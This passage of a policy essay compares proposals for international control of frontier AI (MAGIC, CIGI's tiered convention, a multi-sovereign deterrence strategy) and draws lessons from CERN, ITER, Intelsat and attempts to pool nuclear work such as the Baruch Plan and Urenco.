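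Drills like this would be cheap and useful even without MAGIC, but they would work only for models running on computers a government can reach, not for weights people have already downloaded. Miotti also does not explain who could use the switch against MAGIC itself. World leaders and MAGIC's researchers would decide together when the evidence was good enough to build more powerful systems, so MAGIC would help decide whether it could build them while also setting the limit for everyone else.

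The paper described a scenario in which most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. They did not, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) was still urging governments to act instead of waiting for another warning shot.

### Separating the builder from the judge

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a design that takes the decision away from the laboratory. It combines a broad treaty on shared aims with separate protocols for specific problems, so states could sign an urgent safety protocol without first agreeing on how to divide the economic gains from AI.

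The protocol would sort AI systems by their risk to the world. Systems with negligible risk would face no common rules. Developers and users of systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met global standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection of model weights. Only a joint international laboratory could build or run a system whose risk was tolerable but too high for licensing. Until better safeguards existed, nobody, including the laboratory, could build a system that posed an unacceptable risk.

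This last rule is a major difference from MAGIC. MAGIC's compute cap puts no outside limit on the body it exempts, while the CIGI design sets a level at which the exemption ends.

Several bodies would also review a proposed system before the laboratory could train it. A scientific commission would estimate the danger, using tests of ability and rougher measures such as training compute. An agency would then make a recommendation to a political council, which could authorise the work only if the potential global benefits justified it. A separate adjudicator would settle disputes. Dividing these roles would remove much of the conflict of interest in MAGIC, but some of it would move to the council, which would set both the laboratory's priorities and the limits on acceptable risk. Governments that badly wanted a new medicine might be tempted to loosen those limits.

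The design adapts to surprises better than a fixed cap does. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, the joint laboratory might have almost nothing to do, because licensed companies could build most systems. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, only the laboratory could build many of the most advanced systems, and even the laboratory could not build the most powerful ones.

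The difficulty is measuring the risk. When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to produce a range of estimates and follow the most cautious. As a guide to what society tolerates elsewhere, they note that a nuclear plant must typically keep its chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council chose one in 10,000 as its limit for a catastrophe, and experts put the risk of a proposed system between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The cautious rule would forbid the system. Estimates for advanced AI could easily vary this much, and the laboratory might then be allowed to build only what companies could already build. That may be the right result, but states should know it is possible before they fund the laboratory.

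Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for assessing risk are at an early stage and that adequate assurance may not be possible for an unprecedented technology. Much of the technology for detecting how people use computing power around the world also needs more research. A later paper, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), looks to the highest-security biological laboratories for ways to run such a lab, and compares it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project".

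### Controlling the chips as well as the training

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an online proposal from 2026, would put most of the world's frontier computing under one international organisation. The organisation would gather chips into a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres, and allow AI research above a compute threshold only there. Member states would use the resulting systems on monitored chips for approved purposes.

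The strategy covers running models because a training cap misses much of what makes them powerful. A developer can get more out of a finished model by running many copies at once or giving each more time to reason. Controlling the chips limits both, but it requires much more surveillance than MAGIC and would affect many more businesses.

Its other innovation is to spread the power to stop AI work between the organisation and its members. The organisation could cut off a member's access to models or computing power. Members would hold remote off-switches, and roughly 30% of members acting together could shut down a dangerous project. In an extreme case, a single state could attack a site with missiles, so the sites would be far from cities.

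| Design | What it forbids | Who may build | Who can stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere | MAGIC above the cap; others below it, with national oversight of larger runs | Governments, through cloud companies; MAGIC for its own runs |
| Miotti's expanded MAGIC | The same, plus runs above a lower threshold without evidence of safety | MAGIC above the cap; approved companies between the thresholds | Regulators and world leaders, but with no stated procedure against MAGIC |
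| CIGI's tiered convention | Unacceptable risks everywhere; lesser but serious risks outside the joint laboratory | The joint laboratory; licensed developers for manageable risks | The council, by refusing permission or ordering enforcement |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Research above a compute threshold outside monitored sites, and unapproved uses | Developers at sites under the organisation's supervision | The organisation, a large minority of members, or one state by force |

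Giving more members a switch to stop training would not necessarily make the project safer. If only the builder can stop a run, nobody else can correct its mistakes. But if 30% of members can, a group of states might shut down harmless work to win a larger share of the computing power, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could also shut it down. The missile option would work only if the target did not treat an attack as the start of a war. CIGI's requirement for permission before training is probably more useful, because refusing to start a run is much easier than destroying the building that houses it.

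## What do CERN, ITER and Intelsat show about building things jointly?

No government has tried any of these designs for AI, but states have worked together on other large technical projects. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has thrived for more than seventy years. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is many years late. Intelsat, which built a satellite network, started quickly and at first kept most rivals out, so it is the closest precedent for a joint project paired with a ban on competing ones.

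### CERN's shared costs and open results

CERN took about five years to set up. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the main documents, beginning with a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a European cultural conference in 1949. UNESCO adopted a resolution the next year. In February 1952 European governments created a temporary council to plan the laboratory, so planning did not have to wait for the full treaty. The treaty, dated July 1953, took effect in September 1954.

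None of CERN's founders could match the superpowers alone, and bridge powers have much the same reason to pool AI work today. CERN's original convention, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), names the two accelerators CERN was to build. It rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, but members may withhold their own information for reasons of national security.

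CERN's members pay according to national income. Under the first scale, which covered twelve states, France and the United Kingdom each owed 23.84% of the budget, West Germany 17.70% and Greece less than 1%. From 1955, no state could owe more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme.

Each member has one vote in CERN's governing Council, however much it pays. Under the original rules, a simple majority of the members voting could decide most questions. Appointing the director, changing the scale of contributions or adding a programme required two thirds of all members, and admitting a new state required unanimity. A state could decline to pay for an additional programme, but it then lost its vote on that programme. This let some members go ahead with a project without forcing the rest to fund it or leave. By 1971, CERN's amended *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization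 for Nuclear Research* (1953) also required a two-thirds majority of those voting to adopt a budget.

CERN's *2026 annual contributions* lists 25 members, which together owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays the most, at 20.4%, and Estonia the least, at under 0.2%. The largest payers have some protection against being outvoted. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the finance committee could recommend that report only if a majority of voting members supported it and those supporters paid at least 51% of contributions. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay 48.5%, so they could block a recommendation with the help of almost any fourth member. But the Council makes the final decision, and Estonia's vote there counts as much as Germany's.

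CERN's own engineers build and run the accelerators, and they buy many of the parts from companies in member states. Governments watch where that money goes because they want some of their contribution back, even in pure science. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget, and classes a country as "poorly balanced" if its share of contracts is smaller.

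CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, four years after the treaty. CERN says it made Europe the world leader in high-energy physics and has kept it there, and its output supports this. In 2025, the teams running its ATLAS and CMS detectors submitted 158 papers, and ATLAS found evidence that the Higgs boson sometimes decays into two muons, heavier relatives of the electron.

CERN is good evidence that governments will pay for a shared laboratory for decades without any one of them controlling it. But it had no commercial rivals to suppress, because colliding protons was not profitable. It also did not ask national laboratories to close. Under its convention, CERN must cooperate with them and, where possible, avoid duplicating their work.

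CERN also has little need to guard its results against theft, because it publishes them. An AI consortium would have to protect its model's weights, since anyone who copied them would have the finished product. CERN is a reasonable guide for a joint AI project that does safety research or builds harmless scientific tools, but a poor one for a project that trains models nobody else is allowed to have.

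### ITER's divided work and repeated delays

ITER is an experimental reactor meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, could work as a source of energy on Earth. The idea dates from a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but the parties did not sign the founding treaty until November 2006. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) names seven members: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. They already had a detailed joint design, and the treaty describes the reactor as the next step towards fusion energy. Building it jointly let them share the cost of a very large experiment that might not work.

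Choosing a site for ITER took a good deal of bargaining. Japan wanted to host the reactor, but it went to southern France. According to a 2006 European Commission proposal, Euratom promised Japan that it would support a Japanese candidate for director-general, let Japanese suppliers provide parts that Europe had been due to supply, worth about 10% of the construction cost, and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's 10% contribution would justify.

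Nuclear Engineering International reports that Europe pays 45.6% of ITER's construction cost and each of the other members about 9.1%, and that about nine tenths of the contributions are finished components, systems or buildings. Each member supplies these through a national or European body called a Domestic Agency. This lets governments spend their money at home and gives their companies experience with fusion technology, but it also makes ITER's director responsible for a machine whose suppliers mostly answer to someone else.

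The voting rules make it hard to impose a solution. The members must agree unanimously on the total budget, how to share the costs and who should be director-general. On most other matters they try to reach consensus and, if that fails, hold a vote weighted by their contributions.

ITER's Council approved the project's first full schedule in 2010. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER schedule approved, first plasma due by 2019* gives November 2019 as the target for first plasma, when the machine would first produce the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power-producing reactor, would follow in March 2027. In 2016 the Council moved these dates to 2025 and 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. The plan proposed in 2024 would begin fusion experiments in 2035 with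 deuterium alone and add tritium later, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

Some of the latest delay comes from improvements to the machine. ITER says the 2024 plan includes more heating equipment, more time for testing, and tests of some magnets at their extremely cold operating temperature before installation. The plan also switches the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten.

Costs have risen as well. In a 2018 report on Europe's contribution, EU auditors said that the project was 15 years late and that construction costs were more than €5 billion, or 82%, above the 2010 estimate (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns*, 2018). By October 2025, the auditors' estimate for Europe's contribution had risen by another €4.2 billion, to €25.8 billion (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power*, 2026). The European Court of Auditors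 (2025) also found that the 2024 plan had considerably increased the risk exposure of Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency.

### What the reviews of ITER blamed

The ITER treaty requires an independent assessment of the management every two years. In the summary of the 2013 assessment, the assessors warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. They wanted a new director-general and wanted to cut the number of senior managers at the central office by at least half. They blamed an academic culture that led to long debates and slow decisions. Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research, lists a realistic schedule, stronger systems engineering and a simpler bureaucracy among the other recommendations.

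Better managers alone could not have fixed all of ITER's problems. When the Council unanimously accepted the recommendations in February 2014, ITER (2014) announced reforms to the Domestic Agencies and the Council as well as the central office. The GAO, which audits spending for the US Congress, found that dividing up the work also made planning harder. The US Department of Energy could not turn its own cost estimates into a firm baseline, partly because they depended on the unreliable international schedule that all members shared.

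Science (2014) reports that the ITER Council let only a few senior managers and Council members read the full assessment because it feared outsiders would see ITER as a major failure. That is a bad sign for a project whose main duty would be safety, since a consortium that learned its newest AI system was unsafe would have the same reason to keep quiet. ITER does have an outside check that MAGIC lacks, because it must follow French nuclear safety law and an outside regulator decides whether the reactor may run.

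ITER's performance has improved recently. In July 2026, its engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh in late November and that the last two are due by mid-2027.

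ITER has also survived serious conflict between its members. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still takes part despite European sanctions, and that Europe relies on Russian expertise and technology for the project. The division of work and the rules both make leaving difficult. No member could give notice in the first ten years, the host can never leave, and a departing member still owes its share of the construction cost. This durability is the most encouraging part of ITER's record for an AI consortium meant to include both the United States and China. But ITER gives neither country a decisive advantage over the other, so cooperating on it is much easier than cooperating on frontier AI would be.

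ITER could also be late without being overtaken, since for most of its history nobody else was about to build a fusion power station. That may be changing. Feore reports that the European Commission wants rules and finance for commercial fusion plants in place by 2034, a year before ITER's experiments are due to begin. An AI consortium could work at ITER's pace only if a ban on outside development held for decades. The first revision of ITER's schedule alone delayed first plasma by about six years. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, outsiders would need less than a seven-hundredth as much compute to build the same forbidden system after a delay of that length.

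### Intelsat's American majority

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It had a long lead over Europe in communications satellites, and its government controlled all the launchers in the West. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told regulators that it planned its own global system.

President Kennedy's government chose to build an international satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a historical study by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives three main reasons. The government wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space. It also wanted satellites to carry American influence to developing countries, and it expected AT&T to build a private monopoly that would mostly serve rich countries. European governments considered building a rival but realised they lacked the technology,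 so they negotiated for access to the American system and a say in running it.

Intelsat was set up quickly. In August 1962 Congress authorized COMSAT, a private company owned half by telecommunications carriers and half by the public. The president chose three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites. It had ordered the first one before Intelsat existed, and that satellite went up in April 1965. By 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

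COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, about $2 billion in today's money. Intelsat's members put in capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to what each country had invested, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality. This rule is much better for building something quickly than ITER's practice of deciding in advance who will make each part.

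Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States made the most calls. It also got credit for long-distance domestic ones, because of places such as Hawaii, and ended up with 60.1% of the votes. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes between them, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. (A 17% reduction would actually bring 60.1% down to 49.9%, so one of these figures is probably slightly off. A starting share of 61% would fit.)

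The United States held a majority of the votes in Intelsat, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then overrule Europe. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

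### How Intelsat treated its rivals

Intelsat's interim agreements did not allow separate regional systems. From 1965 an American presidential directive prohibited the launch of other communications satellites in the United States, although armed forces kept their own networks. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The restriction thus relied on launchers, a scarce input that one government controlled, much as a compute cap would rely on advanced chips.

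The United States had secured its early dominance of Intelsat by promising to renegotiate the terms. Talks on permanent terms ran from 1969 to 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the satellites, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They still referred to a single global system but included a procedure for setting up others.

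Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, and rivals arrived gradually. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and France and Germany launched a regional one on an American rocket in 1974. European countries had a regional system of their own running by 1982. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988.

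Competition also weakened the reasons for keeping Intelsat public. Intelsat had to cut prices in rich countries to keep its customers, and because its rules required it to charge everyone the same prices, poor countries got the same cuts. After the Cold War, the United States had much less interest in winning over those countries, and rich members no longer supported the old structure. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

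### The case for copying Intelsat

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat deserves more attention as a model for building AGI. CERN was a scientific project and the Manhattan Project was a military one, but they expect people to use AGI mainly for business. They see Intelsat as proof that several states can build something of great commercial and strategic value together, and that both the leading country and its allies can do better this way than if the leader acts alone.

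MacAskill and Hadshar consider an Intelsat-style AGI project unusually feasible because the United States might accept it. The United States would have primary control through weighted votes, and its allies would have real influence because important decisions would need larger majorities. A small group could sign an interim agreement quickly and admit other countries later, perhaps giving them less access to the technology. MacAskill and Hadshar do not say that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, and they leave open whether states should build AGI jointly.

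Intelsat achieved global coverage five years after its founding agreement, which is strong evidence of its success. The small size of Intersputnik, the rival Soviet network, is weaker evidence, because most long-distance communication in the Soviet Union was domestic and its government had little reason to build an international system. The spread of American influence in developing countries is also weaker evidence, because it had many causes besides satellites.

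Intelsat let governments choose a different technology from the one a company was developing. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which would probably have produced an international system sooner. The American government wanted satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth, partly because these could serve poor countries and military deployments with simpler ground stations. Supporters of a joint AI project hope it would similarly choose a safer design over a faster one. But governments gave up far less by choosing these satellites than they would by accepting the alignment tax on safer AI, because the preferred design needed fewer satellites and much cheaper ground stations, and the first satellite was launched eight months after the agreement.

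MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI would have far greater military value than satellites did, which would make the United States more reluctant to share it. They also note that private companies own most of the AI chips and lead the research, while in the 1960s governments had developed much of the satellite technology. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did then, because it needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This dependence could make a joint project more attractive to Washington, but it would also give the allies a reason to hold out for better terms.

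Promising to renegotiate may be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. American officials in 1964 expected their lead to shrink, so they traded later influence, which they valued less, for control over the early decisions. A country with the best AI might expect its lead to grow, and MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States might then be less willing to make the same trade. Even if it agreed, its allies would have to trust it to give up a majority that had become much more valuable since it signed. MacAskill and Hadshar leave the question of how to enforce such a promise for future work.

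### Speed, secrecy and danger

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 12 European states | Euratom and six countries | United States, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia |
| Votes | One per state | Unanimity on the main financial questions; otherwise weighted by contribution | Weighted by use, with an American majority until 1973 |
| Who did the building | CERN's staff, with parts from industry | Domestic Agencies supply parts for a central team to assemble | Companies that COMSAT hired |
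| Treaty to first working machine | 4 years | 20 years so far | 8 months |
| Secrecy | Published results | Published results, after time to protect inventions | Technical data shared among members |
| Commercial value | Almost none | Large but distant | Large and immediate |
| Military value | No military work | Peaceful use only | Considerable |

Intelsat was faster than ITER partly because one country led it and one company managed it, but it also had an easier job. Engineers had flown communications satellites before Intelsat was founded in 1964, while nobody has yet built a fusion reactor like ITER. An AI consortium that only reproduced existing models could probably move about as fast as Intelsat, if it had the chips and the staff. One that had to invent a provably safe system would have a task more like ITER's, and might be just as slow even if it were well managed.

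None of the three organisations had to keep its main product secret from its own members. CERN publishes its research, ITER's members license their inventions to one another for publicly funded fusion research, and Intelsat's members had free access to its technical data. Sensitive technology stayed outside these arrangements. American rules on arms exports made it hard for Intelsat to get information about military satellites, and the ITER treaty does not require any member to break its own export controls. An AI consortium would find it harder to separate sensitive technology from what its members share, because a model that designs medicines might also help to design weapons.

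The products were also far less dangerous than frontier AI. When France and Germany launched their own satellite, it competed with Intelsat but endangered no one. Intelsat could let its monopoly erode over twenty years because it risked losing only business. If a ban on frontier AI loosened at the same rate, states would be allowing the systems it was meant to prevent. The closest precedents for that problem come from nuclear technology, starting with the 1946 American plan to put dangerous atomic work under international ownership.

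## What happened when states tried to pool dangerous nuclear work?

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to an atomic bomb. National governments would give up the right to do so. Like Intelsat, the plan combined joint development with a ban, but this ban was meant to prevent a catastrophe. The United Nations debated the plan for six months, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Some states later had more success pooling a single dangerous step, enriching uranium, though there was one disastrous leak.

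### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, became head of a committee on controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired its five consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants at first hoped to make a system of inspection work, but by March they had unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard. They gave their reasons in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

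The basic difficulty was that peaceful and military nuclear work were nearly identical in most of their steps. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. If a treaty allowed one purpose and forbade the other, inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended.

Inspectors would also need to be numerous and intrusive. The report cites an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 of them. They would have to check people as well as instruments, including where scientists, and probably students, worked. Able people would not want such dreary jobs, and an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science, so it might not recognise a new kind of factory. Each visit would also imply doubt about a government's honesty, and a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

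The consultants proposed to ban dangerous nuclear work outside an international agency, whatever its purpose. If only the agency could mine uranium, then for anyone else "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". Inspectors who found an unauthorised mine would not need to prove what the ore was for. The consultants still wanted inspection, but they expected most of it to come from the agency's ordinary work. For instance, an engineer advising a power station on its reactor would notice more than a visiting auditor.

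### What the Authority would own

The proposed agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on all dangerous activities. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, turning them into plutonium or enriched uranium fit for a bomb, and making the weapon. The Authority would even study atomic explosives, because it had to know at least as much as anyone who might try to evade it.

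States and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and run small research reactors. They could also build large power reactors under licence, using fuel from the Authority that had been "denatured", or mixed with another form of the same element so that it would not readily explode. The Authority's own reactors would produce electricity as a by-product, and the consultants expected about half of all nuclear power to come from them.

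Under this arrangement, licensed reactors would need fuel that only the Authority could lawfully make, so the Authority could stop supplying a state that violated the rules.

The Authority could not defend a plant against the host country's army. It would therefore spread plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals could seize similar ones.

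Denaturing was the weakest part of the design. The report appeared on 28 March, and by 9 April public doubts had led General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, to convene leading scientists to reassess denaturing, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The consultants had conceded that a state with a large plant and skilled engineers could remove the denaturant. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the plan relied on a speculative technical fix that later experience did not support. Denaturing has never worked well for plutonium, though it partly works for uranium, because ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute for a bomb unless it is enriched further.

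### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made his own changes. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work. But he asked for "managerial control or ownership" rather than ownership alone, which left more room for private mining companies.

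Baruch's most important addition was punishment. He listed five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority, and wanted states to set severe penalties in advance. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto action against themselves or their friends, and Baruch insisted that they give up the veto in atomic matters. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

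The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which began with a ban. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. One UN committee would organise information exchanges and another would check compliance, both under a Security Council that kept its veto.

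In July, Gromyko said critics had misread the enforcement provisions, because the Security Council could also impose sanctions. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he added that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation between nations could make control work.

Each side had proposed the order of steps that suited it. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building some. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to reveal the state of its research and its uranium reserves, the only two things it had to bargain with, before the United States decided whether to continue.

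Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan, and say it amounted to a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted and leave. This advantage predated Baruch's plan. In the original report, Barnard and colleagues had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, and had assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition. Returning to that report would therefore not have removed the main Soviet objection.

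The veto dispute mattered less than it seemed. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. They were right about great powers, because no voting rule could make it safe to punish the Soviet Union. The veto might have mattered more if the violator were a small state with a powerful protector. But Baruch had emphasized the issue so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise.

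The Commission approved the essentials of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a US government summary in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. United Nations records show that the Commission's chairman sent its report the next day to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. The report put the ban on weapons inside a single treaty covering all forms of control, while Gromyko still wanted a separate ban soon, according to a news story from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

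OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department, calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The IAEA, founded five years later, had much weaker powers than the plan had proposed and no monopoly over any nuclear activity.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more problems than it took to make it fail, so clearer proposals and better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They attribute the failure more to the conflict between the two countries and the difficulty of designing a safe transition.

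Soviet determination to have a bomb is probably the best single explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure. Stalin was fully committed to building one after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. But Gromyko was speaking forty years afterward, and historians still know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The American monopoly also gave Stalin a strong reason to want his own bomb, so this explanation is not independent of the others.

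American officials overestimated their lead. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He also relied on a joint effort with Britain to buy up uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the effort controlled 97% of the world's output. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

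If Truman had expected the monopoly to last only four more years, he would have had less to lose by giving it up. A shorter lead could also have made war more tempting. Zaidi and Dafoe describe calls from American generals and journalists to attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in 1949 that Washington demand acceptance of the Baruch Plan and bomb Soviet atomic sites if Moscow refused.

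Secrecy kept American policymakers from knowing how many atomic bombs their own country had. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed they had 196, when the country had about seven. Deciding how much each side could safely reveal was a harder problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the United States where to bomb the Soviet programme, which would have been a serious danger even if the two governments had trusted each other more.

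The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other less and less. A Soviet spy scandal early in 1946 and disputes over Iran and Turkey reduced American support for international control. By the middle of the year, Zaidi and Dafoe say, Washington was negotiating only for propaganda. The sequence of steps was probably not the main cause of the failure, since neither government wanted an agreement enough to search for a fairer one. But sequencing would have been difficult even for willing negotiators. Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures, made before any plant was transferred, could shorten a five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

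The Baruch Plan talks were a single negotiation between two states at the start of the Cold War, so they can't show that international control always fails. Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in them. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs had formally offered to give them up, and a proposal that would normally have looked naive had become official policy, although Baruch and other powerful supporters were never strongly committed to it.

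### Sharing fuel without sharing the know-how

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the history to AI, suggests that targeted, partial enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Later nuclear history gives this some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states have joined, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection. Enrichment is one of the most sensitive steps because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A few groups of states have shared enrichment work or the enriched uranium.

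Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. These fast-spinning cylinders separate the more useful form of uranium from the rest. The three countries' company, Urenco, has plants in all three and enriches uranium for power companies around the world. The governments supervise it through a joint committee and must all agree before it transfers technology elsewhere. Urenco later built a plant in the United States under "black box" terms, which keep the centrifuge design from the host country.

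Eurodif, which France set up in 1973, shared much less. Belgium, Italy and Spain helped pay for a large French plant and received enriched uranium in return, while France kept the technology. Sweden, another founder, soon left, and Iran took over its share.

Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant. After the 1979 revolution, it had a long dispute with France over the loan and the uranium. France eventually repaid the money, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have since used the episode to argue that their country needs to enrich its own uranium. Eurodif protected its technology well, but Iran, which did not have that technology, learned how much it depended on France.

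Urenco's centrifuge technology leaked to Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. He gained access to centrifuge designs, partly by translating German technical documents, and left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used both to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

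A purely Dutch programme could also have employed Khan and lost its own designs, but the partnership made the loss worse by putting German designs within reach of an employee of a Dutch firm. In a consortium, one careless member or contractor can expose the other members' secrets.

The centrifuge also weakened an assumption behind the 1946 plan. The consultants had expected enrichment to be hard to hide because the American plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power, though they had warned that this was "not a law of nature". A centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the electricity those plants needed and can fit in a much less conspicuous building.

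The IAEA's uranium bank, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2017, gives countries a backup supply of reactor fuel material without sharing enrichment technology. The agency bought the material from commercial suppliers and stores up to 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy some if political events cut off its normal supply and it is complying with its inspection agreement. Donors provided about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The bank makes it harder for a government to claim that it needs to enrich uranium to secure its fuel supply, but buyers don't have to promise never to enrich.

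| Arrangement | Who holds the sensitive technology | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (never created) | The Authority | Denatured fuel, electricity and licences for safer work |
| Urenco | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | Enrichment services |
| Eurodif | France | Enriched uranium for the partners |
| IAEA uranium bank | The companies that supplied the bank | Reactor fuel material in an emergency |

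### From uranium to computing power

The 1946 report's most useful idea for AI is to forbid an activity regardless of its purpose. MAGIC's compute cap would apply this idea to large training runs outside the consortium. An inspector who found such a run would not need to determine whether the developer intended it for cancer research or malware.

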